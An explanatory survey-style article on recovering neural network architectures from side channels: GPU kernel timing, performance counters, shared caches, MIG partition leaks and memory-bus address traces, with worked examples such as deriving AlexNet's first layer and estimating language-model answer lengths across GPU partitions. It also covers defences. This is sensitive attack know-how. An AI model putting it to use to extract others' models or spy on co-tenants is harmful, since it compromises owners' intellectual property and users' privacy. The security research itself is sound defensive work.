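# Recovering neural network architectures from GPU power, timing and memory traces

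## How a network's structure shows in a GPU's behaviour

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Most large networks run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of these operations at once. The operations differ in how long they take, how much current they draw and how much data they move between the chip and its memory. These differences form a side channel, which is information that a computation leaks through its timing or physical behaviour rather than its intended output. Cryptographers have used side channels since the 1990s to find secret keys. Since 2018, security researchers have also used the timing, memory traffic, power draw and electromagnetic emissions of GPUs to work out the structure of hidden networks running on them.

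GPU traces mostly reveal a network's architecture: the number, types, order and dimensions of its layers. The architecture does not include the weights, which are the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the network does with a particular input.

### Why anyone wants an architecture

The most obvious reason to recover an architecture is to copy it. A good design usually takes a long and expensive search, which a competitor can skip by learning the dimensions of every layer. The competitor must still train the copy, but Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) describe one way to avoid this in *SoK*, their survey of physical side-channel attacks on neural networks. If the hidden network is a standard design, its owner may have kept the public weights, which the competitor can download. Recovering the architecture is also a first step towards extracting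 private weights, since every weight-extraction method in the survey either recovers the architecture first or assumes that the attacker knows it.

The other main motive is to fool the network. An adversarial example is an input, often an image, that has been changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network misclassify it. Such changes are easiest to find by looking inside the network. An attacker who can't do that may build a substitute model, which *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines as a model that an adversary trains to mimic the target. The attacker finds changes that fool the substitute, then tries them on the real network.

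Adversarial images crafted on a substitute network tend to fool the target more often when the two architectures are more alike. In *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019) report success rates of 14.6 to 25.5 per cent without knowledge of the architecture, and 75.9 per cent with an architecture they had recovered from a GPU's memory traffic. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) separate the effect of architecture from that of weights. They trained several standard image classifiers independently on the same small photographs, then tested adversarial images crafted on one against another. Images crafted on one ResNet-18 fooled a second ResNet-18, with different weights, in 97.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 10.1 per cent for images crafted on AlexNet, an older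 and shallower design. A matching architecture did not always work best, however, as images from the much deeper ResNet-101 fooled VGG-16 more often (83.0 per cent) than images from another VGG-16 did (74.3 per cent).

### Layers and GPU kernels

A layer transforms an array of numbers and passes the result to the next layer. In networks for images, the array is a stack of grids, one per channel. A colour photograph has three channels (red, green and blue), and layers deeper in the network often have hundreds. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the stack and computes a weighted sum at every position. A fully connected layer computes each output as a weighted sum of all its inputs. Other layers, which need less computation, sit between these. Normalisation layers rescale the values. Activation layers apply a simple function to each value, most commonly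 ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Pooling layers shrink the grids, for example by keeping only the largest value in each small window. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, add attention layers, which compute the output for each position in a text using information from other positions.

A network's designer chooses each layer's dimensions and settings, such as kernel size, channel count, hidden width or number of attention heads. Side-channel researchers mostly call these hyperparameters. Elsewhere in machine learning, the word also covers training settings such as the learning rate, which are not used when a trained network runs.

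Programmers rarely write GPU instructions themselves. They describe the network in a framework such as PyTorch, whose control code runs on the computer's main processor (the CPU). *PyTorch* (2019), the paper that presented the framework, describes how this code turns the network into a linear sequence of operations and places them in the GPU's first-in-first-out queue. Each item in the queue is a GPU kernel, a program launched on the GPU, usually to carry out one operation of the network. (The grid of weights in a convolution is also called a kernel, but the two are unrelated.) According to PyTorch's documentation, *CUDA semantics*, each device executes operations in the order they enter the queue. Unless the programmer arranges otherwise, GPU kernels therefore run in the same order as the network's layers.

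Hu and colleagues note that a single convolution layer can become more than ten GPU kernels, because NVIDIA's cuDNN library selects among seven ways of computing it while the network runs. An observer therefore cannot tell how many layers a network has just by counting its kernels. A typical network in their study produced between 65 and 1,500 kernels.

Activity drops between one GPU kernel and the next, partly because of the way a kernel ends. The GPU divides a kernel's work into blocks and spreads them over its streaming multiprocessors, the units that do the arithmetic. In an example from NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*, a chip with eight multiprocessors has twelve blocks to run. It runs eight first, then the remaining four, which leaves half the multiprocessors idle in the second round. The next kernel normally starts only when the last block has finished. In *Understanding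 GPU Megakernels*, Qiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) timed this changeover on NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, and found that every multiprocessor was idle for about one microsecond. They tested a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, which went through 80 changeovers for each token (word or piece of a word) it generated. The gaps added up to between 50 and 100 microseconds per token, or roughly 4 to 9 per cent of the time taken to generate it.

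Gaps grow longer when the CPU cannot fill the queue fast enough. *Eliminating Hidden Serialization in Multi-Node Megakernel Communication* (2026) cites measurements in which two A100 GPUs were idle for 60 to 90 per cent of each pass through a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Launch gaps and communication between the two GPUs each accounted for a large fraction of the idle time.

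These drops appear in a trace, a series of measurements over time of a quantity such as current, field strength or memory traffic. How clearly they appear depends on the sampling rate, the number of measurements per second. An instrument must take about a million measurements per second to get even one during a one-microsecond gap. At lower rates, an observer relies on longer gaps and on the change in measured level from one GPU kernel to the next.

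A network does not have to run as a sequence of separate GPU kernels with gaps between them. The gaps waste time, and compilers already remove some of them by fusing neighbouring operations, such as a convolution and the activation after it, into one GPU kernel. A megakernel runs the whole network as a single GPU kernel. According to *MPK* (2025), PyTorch and the other common compilers could not produce megakernels at the end of 2025, and specialists wrote them by hand for particular models. More general tools have followed, but *ForgeMegakernel* (2026), which presents one of them, still describes the conventional engine as running several hundred GPU kernels for each token. Many engines now replay a recorded sequence of launches, which removes most of the CPU's work but not the transitions between GPU kernels. An observer of a megakernel would not see the pauses between kernels. The work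 inside it would still alternate between heavy and light operations, although the scheduler is designed to overlap them.

### How long a layer takes

The time a GPU kernel takes depends mainly on how much arithmetic it does and how much data it moves. The GPU can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the pace. NVIDIA's guide expresses this as a simple estimate:

duration ≈ the larger of (operations ÷ compute rate) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

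When a GPU runs a convolution with 3×3 kernels, 256 input channels, 256 output channels and a 56×56 output grid on 64 images at once, it computes 56 × 56 × 256 values per image, or about 51 million in total. Each value is a weighted sum over 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 inputs, so the layer takes 118 billion multiply-and-add steps, or 237 billion operations, since NVIDIA counts each step as two. A GPU that performs 10 trillion operations a second, a round figure for a good graphics card of the late 2010s, needs about 24 milliseconds. Reading the input and writing the output at 32-bit precision takes less than a millisecond at 500 gigabytes a second, so the arithmetic determines how long the layer takes. Today's data-centre chips are far faster. MLC's *What Makes a Kernel Fast* gives 2,000 trillion operations a second for NVIDIA's B200 at 16-bit precision. At that rate, the same convolution would take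 just over a tenth of a millisecond.

The activation layer that follows reads 51 million four-byte values and writes as many back. Moving this data, about 411 megabytes in total, takes 0.8 milliseconds at the same bandwidth, while the arithmetic would take about five microseconds. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the layer's speed, and the layer lasts about one twenty-ninth as long as the convolution.

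The two layers therefore differ in how long they run and which part of the chip they keep busy, and a sensor can detect both differences. NVIDIA's guide compares layers by arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved. At 16-bit precision, a ReLU has an intensity of 0.25 and a pooling layer 2.25, while a large fully connected layer reaches 315 on a batch of 512. On a batch of one, the same fully connected layer has an intensity of only 1, and memory limits its speed too. A layer's signature therefore depends on the batch size and the chip.

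Within those limits, duration carries information about dimensions. If the designer halves the number of output channels, the convolution's time halves too. The difficulty is that many other changes have the same effect, as the estimate shows for a few variants of the example, all with a 56×56 output, a batch of 64 and the same GPU:

| Kernel size | Input channels | Output channels | Convolution | Activation after it |
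|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 256 | 256 | 23.7 ms | 0.82 ms |
| 3×3 | 256 | 128 | 11.8 ms | 0.41 ms |
| 3×3 | 128 | 512 | 23.7 ms | 1.64 ms |
| 1×1 | 768 | 768 | 23.7 ms | 2.47 ms |
| 5×5 | 256 | 92 | 23.6 ms | 0.30 ms |

Four of the five convolutions take practically the same time, and duration alone cannot distinguish a 3×3 kernel with 256 channels from a 1×1 kernel with 768. The neighbouring activation layer provides more information because its duration depends only on how many values it handles. That duration reveals the number of output channels, which must equal the number of input channels in the next convolution. Maia and colleagues use the same property when they estimate a convolution's dimensions from its own part of the trace and the part that follows. The times of a chain of layers whose dimensions must match therefore narrow down the architecture much more than the time of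 a single layer.

Real hardware departs from the estimate, sometimes in ways that help the observer. Horváth and colleagues could distinguish the electromagnetic traces of a 3×4 kernel and a 4×3 kernel on a square input, although the two need exactly the same number of multiplications. Their chip was a reconfigurable accelerator, not a GPU, but the same explanation should apply to GPUs. The order in which a chip fetches and processes data also affects its trace, and the operation count does not capture that order. Other departures hinder the observer, and NVIDIA warns that the estimate holds only when there is enough work to fill the chip. With less work, fixed delays dominate, and a layer's duration no longer tracks its size.

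### Where the observer stands

How much of this an observer can see depends on position, and the published experiments use three.

A co-located program runs on the same machine, or the same GPU, as the network under observation. It cannot read the network's memory, but because the two share hardware, it can time its own requests while the other program fills a cache, or observe how the GPU switches between them. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025), a survey of the field, classes this as remote access because everything happens in software. This approach suits cloud data centres, where strangers rent parts of the same machine. It is also the easiest kind of access for an operator to prevent, by not sharing the machine.

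A tap on memory or a bus records the time and address of each request between chips, and whether it is a read or a write. Hu and colleagues consider an attacker who holds the device, such as a self-driving car's computer, and taps the connections from the GPU to its memory and to the CPU. Their experiment imitated this tap with NVIDIA's profiling software. The attacker does not need the data itself, so encrypting it offers no protection. The tap gives the number of bytes moved, the second half of the duration estimate, almost directly.

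An external sensor measures the current flowing into the GPU or the fields that current produces. Maia and colleagues placed a magnetic sensor within millimetres of the power cable, in the near field, where the signal is clean but fades quickly with distance. Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, measured the far field, the radio emission that travels metres from the device. An external sensor needs no software on the machine and leaves no entry in its logs. But its signal combines all the chip's activity, without addresses or labels, so the observer must infer the layers from the signal's level and rhythm.

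### Identification, reconstruction and profiling

The experiments also differ in what they infer from the trace. In identification, the observer chooses from a list of known models or kinds of workload the one that most probably produced the trace. *CNN Architecture Extraction on Edge GPU*, for example, uses electromagnetic emissions to identify which of 15 popular image classifiers is running on an NVIDIA Jetson Nano, a small embedded computer. The categories can be much broader. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) ask only whether a GPU is training a model, running one or doing something unrelated to AI. A plain classifier always returns an entry from its list, even when the true answer is not on it.

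In reconstruction, the observer recovers the layers and hyperparameters of a network that was not among the training examples. This is a far larger problem than recognising a known network. Mohammadi and colleagues cite 5.4 trillion possible configurations for VGG-16, which has only 16 layers with weights. Reconstruction is manageable because real networks are repetitive and researchers rule out unusual designs in advance. Horváth and colleagues found that the methods in their survey assume square convolution kernels, mostly of odd width between 1 and 11, and usually a stride (the step by which a kernel moves) of 1 or 2. If a network breaks one of these assumptions, the observer may reconstruct it incorrectly without any sign of the error in the result.

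High accuracy in identifying networks is weak evidence that reconstructing their architectures would work. For example, fifteen networks may differ so much in total running time that a classifier can tell them apart without locating any layers.

Both tasks normally rely on profiling, in which the observer trains the recovery model on traces from their own hardware, where the true layers are known, before applying it to the target. Horváth and colleagues report that all the attacks in their survey assume access to an identical device. For reconstruction, Hu et al., Maia et al. and Xiao et al. all profiled randomly generated networks so that the model would learn what layers look like in general rather than memorise a few well-known designs. Results are most fragile at the profiling stage, because a different GPU, a new software version or an unfamiliar set of GPU kernels can change the traces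 so that they no longer match the patterns the model learned.

### How researchers score the result

Two measures of recovery accuracy recur. Layer segmentation accuracy is the share of time steps in a trace that the recovery model assigns to the correct layer type. Normalised edit distance compares the recovered list of layers with the true one, without regard to time. It is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the recovered list, divided by the length of the true list, so a perfect recovery scores zero. Hu and colleagues borrowed it from speech recognition, where transcripts can also have missing, extra or wrong words.

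Segmentation accuracy and normalised edit distance can give different error rates for the same mistake. Suppose a 100-step trace covers a convolution (80 time steps), normalisation (6), ReLU (4), pooling (4) and a fully connected layer (6). The recovery model mislabels the ReLU as normalisation and returns four layers. Four time steps have the wrong label, so segmentation accuracy is 96 per cent, an error of 4 per cent. The recovered list needs one insertion to match the true list of five layers, so the normalised edit distance is 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2, an error of 20 per cent.

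The gap between the two measures is widest where long layers dominate the trace, as they usually do. In the test data of Maia and colleagues, convolutions made up three quarters of all time steps, so a model could do well on segmentation while missing many of the short layers. Brief errors in the middle of a long layer raise the edit distance more. If the model labels two time steps inside the convolution as pooling, segmentation accuracy is still 98 per cent, but one layer becomes three and the edit distance rises to 0.4.

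Some errors in a recovered layer sequence matter more than others. When Hu and colleagues reconstructed ResNet-34, the only errors in the sequence they print were two extra ReLUs, and every convolution was in place. Maia and colleagues tested the effect of errors by altering AlexNet at random and retraining it. Its image classification accuracy fell as the distance from the original grew from 0.05 to 0.28. Neither measure covers hyperparameters, so a recovered network can have an edit distance of zero and still have the wrong number of channels in every layer. Xiao and colleagues therefore report hyperparameter accuracy separately.

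## From 2018: programs sharing a machine read its counters, caches and scheduling

Some of the earliest attacks used a program that shares a chip with the network and competes with it for caches, memory and arithmetic units. The attacker measures changes in that program's performance to infer information about the network.

### Performance counters on a shared GPU

GPUs contain performance counters, which record events such as cache misses, memory writes and stalled instructions. Programmers use them to find out why their code is slow. In 2018 NVIDIA let ordinary users read the counters, but only for their own GPU kernels. *Rendered Insecure* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker could still use those readings to learn about other programs on the GPU. For example, if another program pushes the attacker's data out of a shared cache, the attacker's count of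 cache misses rises.

The attack program had ordinary user permissions and ran on the same GPU at the same time as the target, which NVIDIA's multi-process service allows. It launched a long series of short GPU kernels that exercised the caches, memory and arithmetic units, and recorded the counters after each one.

The target was a simple network-training program from Rodinia, a collection of standard GPU test programs. The researchers varied its input layer from 64 to 65,536 neurons and recorded ten runs at each size. They reduced each counter's trace to summary statistics, such as its average, slope and skew, and trained three standard classifiers to predict the layer's size from them. The best classifier, which used the three training examples nearest to each trace, reached a precision of 88.6 per cent. The most informative counters included those for memory writes, cache traffic and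 stalled instructions, as expected if a larger layer moves more data.

Naghibijouybari and colleagues recovered one dimension of one simple network, using a classifier to choose among sizes included in its training data. They did not test whether an attacker could recover the number, types or order of layers, so the experiment supports a narrower claim than their statement that an attacker can "reconstruct the internal structure of a neural network with high accuracy".

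In the same study, the researchers also measured the amount of free GPU memory, which a program could query about 16,000 times a second. Browsers reserve GPU memory as they draw a page, and the researchers used these reservations to identify the front pages of 200 popular websites with 90.4 per cent precision. They did not try this on a neural network, but they tested defences against it on 50 websites. A severe limit on the number of queries left precision at about 40 per cent, while rounding the reported memory to steps of eight megabytes cut it to about 7 per cent. The researchers expected similar limits to work for performance counters but did not test them.

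### Delays when a GPU changes programs

Two programs on one GPU often take turns instead of running simultaneously, which is called time-slicing. *Leaky DNN*, an attack Wei and colleagues presented in 2020, exploits the switches between programs. The attacker again needs a program on the same GPU. Mohammadi and colleagues explain in their survey that a switch can leave behind data in the chip's registers and small differences in timing, both of which depend on the program that has just stopped. Wei and colleagues used the timing differences to recover details of the network's architecture, including layer dimensions.

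This is a more ambitious target than the size of a single input layer. But time-slicing also limits what the attacker can see, because several short layers may run within one turn, and the delay that follows reflects their combined effect.

### Counting blocks in a CPU's cache

*Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) gives the clearest account of how a shared cache reveals layer dimensions, using networks running on a CPU. Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas chose CPUs because companies such as Facebook and Amazon then used them widely to run trained networks. The results below are from the final version, published in 2020.

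Yan and colleagues assume that the attacker's program runs on the same processor chip as the network but on a different core, so the two share only the last and largest cache. The attacker knows nothing about the network in advance but can study the mathematical library it uses. By timing its own memory reads, the attacker's program can tell whether the network has recently used a particular piece of the library's code. The researchers took these measurements with Flush+Reload, which requires both programs to share one copy of the library in memory, and with Prime+Probe, which needs no shared copy but gives a noisier signal. Most cloud providers prevent the sharing that Flush+Reload requires.

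Either way, the attacker learns when the library starts each step of a matrix multiplication. Many libraries turn a convolution into exactly that, by stretching each set of kernel weights into a row and each patch of the input into a column. The multiplication then has three dimensions:

- the number of output channels
- the number of input channels times the kernel width squared
- the number of positions in the output grid.

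Large matrices do not fit in the cache, so the library cuts them into blocks and works through them in three nested loops. The number of passes through each loop is the matrix dimension divided by the block size, rounded up. Suppose the library multiplies a matrix of 14 rows and 10 columns by one of 10 rows and 20 columns, with unrealistically small blocks:

| Loop | Dimension | Block size | Work in each pass | Range from counting passes | Final estimate |
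|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner | 14 rows of the first matrix | 4 | 4, 4, 3, 3 | 13 to 16 | 14 |
| Middle | 10, the dimension they share | 4 | 4, 3, 3 | 9 to 12 | 10 |
| Outer | 20 columns of the second matrix | 8 | 8, 6, 6 | 17 to 24 | 20 |

The attacker counts four passes through the inner loop, which shows only that the first matrix has between 13 and 16 rows. The attacker can find the exact number because OpenBLAS, the open-source library in the main experiment, divides the remaining work equally between the last two passes when the last block would be incomplete. Here the final pass takes about three quarters as long as a full one, so it handles three rows, and the total is 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14. The same comparison gives 10 for the middle loop.

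The attacker also has to tell the middle and outer loops apart, because the trace shows only nine repetitions of the inner loop. These could come from three passes of each loop, or from nine passes of one and a single pass of the other. OpenBLAS copies the second matrix in narrow strips, and the number of strips per repetition distinguishes these cases. If each strip is two columns wide, the first outer pass needs four strips per repetition and the last two passes need three. Six of the nine repetitions have three strips, and these belong to two outer passes, so each outer pass contains three middle passes. The strip counts also show that the second matrix has (4 + 3 + 3) × 2 = 20 columns.

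On the researchers' machine, the real blocks measured 512, 256 and 16,384, and the strips 24. The attack always found the number of output channels because the strips were so narrow. An error of up to 24 matters little if channel counts are multiples of 64, as the researchers assumed. The other two dimensions were harder to recover, because when a dimension is no larger than two blocks, the attacker has no full pass to compare with the shorter ones and learns only a range of possible sizes. This happened in most layers of the second and third of ResNet-50's four modules (repeated groups of layers).

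The rules of network design then narrow the candidates. In the earlier example, a 3×3 convolution with 256 input and output channels took as long as a 1×1 convolution with 768. Both have matrices with a dimension of 3,136 for the grid positions, but the other two dimensions are 256 and 2,304 for the first convolution and 768 and 768 for the second. If the previous layer has 256 output channels, then 2,304 ÷ 256 = 9, so the kernel must be three wide.

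The same rule can turn a range into a single value. For one layer of ResNet-50, Yan and colleagues could place the second dimension only between 68 and 384. They had measured 118 output channels in the layer before it. If that layer feeds directly into this one, the dimension must be 118 times a square number. The next possibility after 118 is 472, which is too large, so the kernel must be 1×1. (The measured 118 is itself slightly wrong, and rounding to a multiple of 64 corrects it to 128.)

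When the number of grid positions falls, the attacker can infer that the network uses pooling or a longer stride, but not which. From an unusually long pause between multiplications, the attacker can infer a shortcut, a connection that adds an earlier layer's output to a later one's. This failed in the last two modules of ResNet-50, where small matrices made the pauses too short to be useful.

The researchers tested two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with OpenBLAS and with MKL, Intel's closed-source library. They report the number of candidate architectures left at the end:

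| Library and method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| No side channel | 5.4 × 10¹² | 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| OpenBLAS, either method | 16 | 512 |
| MKL, Flush+Reload | 64 | 6,144 |
| MKL, Prime+Probe | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

With 16 candidates left, an attacker can train them all and keep the one that best matches the target. Yan and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $2,000 for VGG-16 and $74,000 for ResNet-50, assuming two days on a rented GPU per candidate. The MKL results are worse because MKL handles small matrices with a single loop, which Prime+Probe could not track.

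The starting figures depend on assumptions that help the attacker. They count each of the five distinct layers of VGG-16 and the four distinct modules of ResNet-50 once. They also allow only square kernels up to 11 wide and channel counts in multiples of 64, so a network with a 100-channel layer would fall outside the search. Each network ran on a single thread, and the attack recovered no weights.

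None of this was measured on a GPU, and the method does not transfer directly. GPU libraries also multiply matrices in blocks, but they run the blocks in parallel on many multiprocessors, so an attacker has no neat sequence of passes to count. Naghibijouybari and colleagues judged conventional cache attacks "virtually impossible" on GPUs because thousands of threads use the small caches at once, and an attacker can hardly tell which thread caused a given miss. Later researchers made such attacks work on GPUs.

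The reasoning used to infer an architecture is easier to reuse on other hardware than the measurement technique. On any chip, the matrix dimensions determine the number of blocks, which affects running time and memory traffic. Each layer's output must still match the next layer's input, however the measurements are taken. Researchers who tapped memory buses, for example, applied the same rules to the sizes of data transfers.

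### NVIDIA restricts the counters and divides the GPU

Naghibijouybari and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA before publication and understood that the company would let administrators block ordinary users from the counters. NVIDIA rated the flaw's severity 2.2 out of 10 (low) and released updated drivers in February 2019. Ubuntu's security database entry for the flaw, *CVE-2018-6260* (2018), gives it a score of 5.5 (medium). The entry also lists local access to the machine as a requirement for an attack, and renting part of a shared server can provide that access.

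*Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) notes that NVIDIA's profiler still typically requires privileged access and that security-sensitive installations disable it entirely. But *NVBleed* (2025) reports that ordinary users could read counters for NVLink, the fast connection between NVIDIA GPUs in the same server.

Even when the counters are hidden, a program can detect competition for shared hardware by timing its own work. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), introduced with the A100 in 2020, reduces this competition by dividing one GPU into as many as seven instances, each with its own multiprocessors, section of the main cache, memory controllers and memory channels. Gu and colleagues confirmed by experiment that a program in one instance cannot push data belonging to a program in another instance out of the cache. They report that MIG defeats the earlier attacks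 that relied on shared caches, arithmetic units and performance counters.

MIG instances still share some hardware. On Ampere chips such as the A100, they share part of the translation lookaside buffer, a small store of recently used memory addresses. An attacker could use it to identify which image classifier a neighbour was running, but only while the model was loading. NVIDIA says the next generation, Hopper, fixes this. All instances also share the PCIe connection to the CPU. Gu and colleagues consider attacks through it weak when a trained model fits entirely in GPU memory, because little data then crosses the connection.

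### From one GPU to another

Giving each customer a whole GPU does not necessarily isolate them either, if the GPUs in a server can reach each other's memory. In *Spy in the GPU-box* (2023), Dutta and colleagues used a program on one GPU to attack a network on another. The program competes for the target GPU's cache, which requires access to that GPU's memory, as Gu and colleagues point out. MIG does not prevent this, because it only separates users of a single GPU.

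The work demonstrates both a covert channel and a side channel. In the covert channel, two cooperating programs pass a message by deliberately creating and measuring competition for the cache. This proves that a signal gets through and how fast, but the sender is designed to make that signal as easy to detect as possible. In the side channel, the target does not cooperate. Mohammadi and colleagues note that Dutta and colleagues also inferred information about a model running on the remote GPU, which is stronger evidence for architecture recovery. However, SecurityWeek reports that Dutta and colleagues ran all their experiments in a quiet environment and acknowledged that other applications would add noise in practice.

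### Across a partition

Gu and colleagues found a leak between MIG instances on the H100, a Hopper chip, even though MIG divides the cache. The leak comes from memory barriers, which make a program finish its earlier reads and writes before it begins later ones. Every GPU kernel launch triggers barriers, and on the H100 these slightly delay one kind of memory read in the cache sections of other instances. An attacker who times such reads can tell when a program in another instance is launching GPU kernels, without privileged access or shared data.

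The researchers first built a covert channel, in which the sender launched GPU kernels to send a one and stayed idle to send a zero. The channel carried at most 1.57 kilobits a second. They then turned to targets that did not cooperate.

The main test used 20 language models from the public repository Hugging Face, with varied prompts and 300 traces of each model. A neural network trained on these traces identified the model with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 94.28 per cent. Each three-second trace held 15,000 measurements. One of the models, GPT-Neo 1.3B, launches about 19,000 GPU kernels in a single run, so the trace cannot show every launch separately. The classifier must have relied on differences between models in how the density of launches changes over time. This is enough to pick a model from a list of 20, but far from enough to recover its layers.

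Gu and colleagues also used the traces to estimate the lengths of prompts and answers. A language model first processes the whole prompt and then produces its answer one token at a time, and launches are denser in the second stage. From the duration of that stage, they determined the exact number of tokens in GPT-Neo's answers in 97.4 per cent of cases, for answers of 30 to 100 tokens. Prompt length was harder to recover, and very difficult for Llama-3.2 1B, which processes its prompt too quickly.

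These results depend on the target handling one request at a time. If it processes several together, the attacker may see several answer lengths but cannot match them to prompts. Gu and colleagues think single requests are common on small MIG instances, which is plausible for personal use but less so for a busy service. Other tenants also interfere, because the attacker cannot tell which of them caused a slow read. The covert channel's capacity fell by half, to 0.77 kilobits a second, when two other programs each launched 3,000 GPU kernels a second. The classifier would probably lose accuracy too.

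The attack also depends on the chip. The H200, another Hopper model, behaved like the H100. On the older A100 and A30, barriers still crossed between instances, so two cooperating programs could still communicate. But launching a GPU kernel did not trigger these barriers, so an ordinary language model leaked no information.

### Which routes are open on current cloud GPUs

A customer who rents an entire server is safe from all these attacks because nobody else's program runs on it. Where customers share hardware, their exposure depends on how the operator divides it.

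An ordinary user on a properly configured machine can no longer read the GPU's general performance counters, as *Rendered Insecure* did. NVIDIA GPUs still use time-slicing by default when several programs share one without MIG, so the condition that *Leaky DNN* exploited persists wherever an operator lets different customers take turns on a GPU. However, an attacker who needs the counters to measure it faces the same restriction. Attacks between GPUs remain possible if the operator lets one customer's program reach memory on another's GPU, or leaves the NVLink counters readable.

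The barrier route works on the H100 and H200 with MIG enabled. Gu and colleagues reported it to NVIDIA in June 2025, and it worked with every driver they tried, the latest from July 2025. They could not test MIG together with NVIDIA's confidential computing, which encrypts and isolates a customer's work, because NVIDIA had not yet released a driver that supported both.

*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several newer attacks that also cross the boundaries between customers. *Veiled Pathways* describes leaks from parts of the GPU outside its cores, and one of its attacks identifies a neighbour's language model from readings of PCIe traffic. GhostAccess uses the CPU's last-level cache, which certain GPU memory writes can reach, to identify AI workloads with over 99 per cent accuracy. Like *Behind Bars*, both identify previously observed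 models or workloads but do not reconstruct unfamiliar architectures.

Operators can prevent some of these leaks themselves. After other researchers used power readings to identify models, NVIDIA advised operators to disable telemetry on GPUs that use MIG or confidential computing. Doing so would also remove the PCIe readings. The barrier leak is harder to remove because it comes from the hardware. Gu and colleagues suggest hiding it with extra barriers from a second instance, or merging a network's work into fewer, longer GPU kernels, as megakernels do for speed. They tested no chip newer than the H200, so it is unclear whether the leak exists on the B200 or NVIDIA's other Blackwell GPUs.

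## From 2018: memory addresses and bus traffic reveal layer sizes

An attacker who taps the connection between a chip and its memory can see which addresses the chip uses, even if the device encrypts the data. In *Reverse Engineering Convolutional Neural Networks Through Side-channel Information Leaks*, Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018) showed that these addresses can reveal layer sizes. They studied an accelerator, a chip designed specifically for neural networks, rather than a GPU. Their attacker could also choose the accelerator's inputs.

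The accelerator runs one layer at a time. It writes the layer's output to external memory, then reads it back as the next layer's input. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that the attacker can therefore spot a new layer when the chip starts to read addresses it has just written. The attacker can also tell the types of data apart by how the chip accesses them. The chip reads weights but never overwrites them, reads inputs at the start of a layer, and mostly writes outputs. Each type occupies a continuous block of addresses, so the length of the block shows how many values it holds. Shortcut connections appear as reads from a block that a much earlier layer wrote.

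The attacker now knows how many inputs, outputs and weights each layer has. Kernel width, stride and channel count do not appear in the trace, but only a few combinations fit these totals.

### AlexNet's first layer

The first layer of AlexNet takes a colour image 227 pixels wide and 227 high, with three channels. It uses 34,848 weights and produces 290,400 output values. Suppose that the kernels and the output grid are square, and call the kernel width F, the output width W and the number of output channels D. Then:

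W² × D = 290,400

3 × F² × D = 34,848, so F² × D = 11,616

Dividing the first equation by the second removes D and leaves W² ÷ F² = 25, so the output must be five times as wide as the kernel. F and D are whole numbers, so F² must divide 11,616 exactly, which leaves only six possible kernel widths.

The stride, S, decides between them. A kernel that starts at the left edge of the image has 227 − F pixels left to travel and stops every S pixels, so

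W = (227 − F) ÷ S + 1, with the division rounded down.

This assumes the image has no padding (a border of zeros that designers sometimes add around it). An attacker can also reasonably assume that the stride is no larger than the kernel, since the layer would otherwise skip some pixels.

| Kernel width | Output channels | Output width | Stride needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,616 | 5 | 46 to 56 | larger than the kernel |
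| 2 | 2,904 | 10 | 23 to 25 | larger than the kernel |
| 4 | 726 | 20 | between 11.1 and 11.8 | not a whole number |
| 11 | 96 | 55 | 4 | fits |
| 22 | 24 | 110 | between 1.8 and 1.9 | not a whole number |
| 44 | 6 | 220 | less than 1 | impossible |

Only an 11×11 kernel with a stride of 4 and 96 channels remains, and these are AlexNet's real settings. Running time provides a separate check. Each output value takes 3 × F² multiplications, or 363 for an 11-wide kernel and 1,452 for a 22-wide one, so the layer with the wider kernel would take about four times as long.

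Other layers are harder to identify, partly because pooling may shrink a convolution's output before it reaches memory. Hua and colleagues could not tell whether AlexNet's second layer had 5×5 kernels and 256 channels followed by pooling, or 10×10 kernels and 64 channels without pooling. Both use 614,400 weights and store 43,264 output values. Timing hardly helps, because the first needs about 448 million multiplications and the second 415 million, a difference of 7 per cent.

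The first layer had two possible configurations, the second had two (each of which determined the third layer) and the fifth had six, which makes 24 candidate networks. Hua and colleagues trained all of them. The networks' accuracy on a standard image test ranged from 46.5 to 58.8 per cent, so a competitor could discard the poor designs without knowing which was the original.

SqueezeNet, a newer network, initially had too many possible combinations to train. But it consists mostly of one repeated module, and the researchers cut the list to nine candidates by assuming that every copy had the same settings. Large differences between the nine appeared after three passes through the training data, compared with about 70 for full training. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) tries to shorten such lists further by using the regular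 way some accelerators reuse data.

Hua and colleagues also recovered the ratio of each weight to the bias (a constant that the layer adds), though not the weights themselves, and only on accelerators that reduce memory traffic by not storing zeros. Since ReLU turns negative values into zeros, the attacker can tell whether an output is positive by whether the chip writes it. Suppose the attacker sends an image that is black except for one pixel of brightness x. An output that depends on this pixel equals w × x + b, where w is a weight and b is the bias. If the chip begins to write the output when x passes 0.25, then 0.25w + b = 0, so the weight is −4 times the bias. The attacker repeats the search with other pixels to find the ratios for the other weights.

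### Reading layers from a GPU's memory traffic

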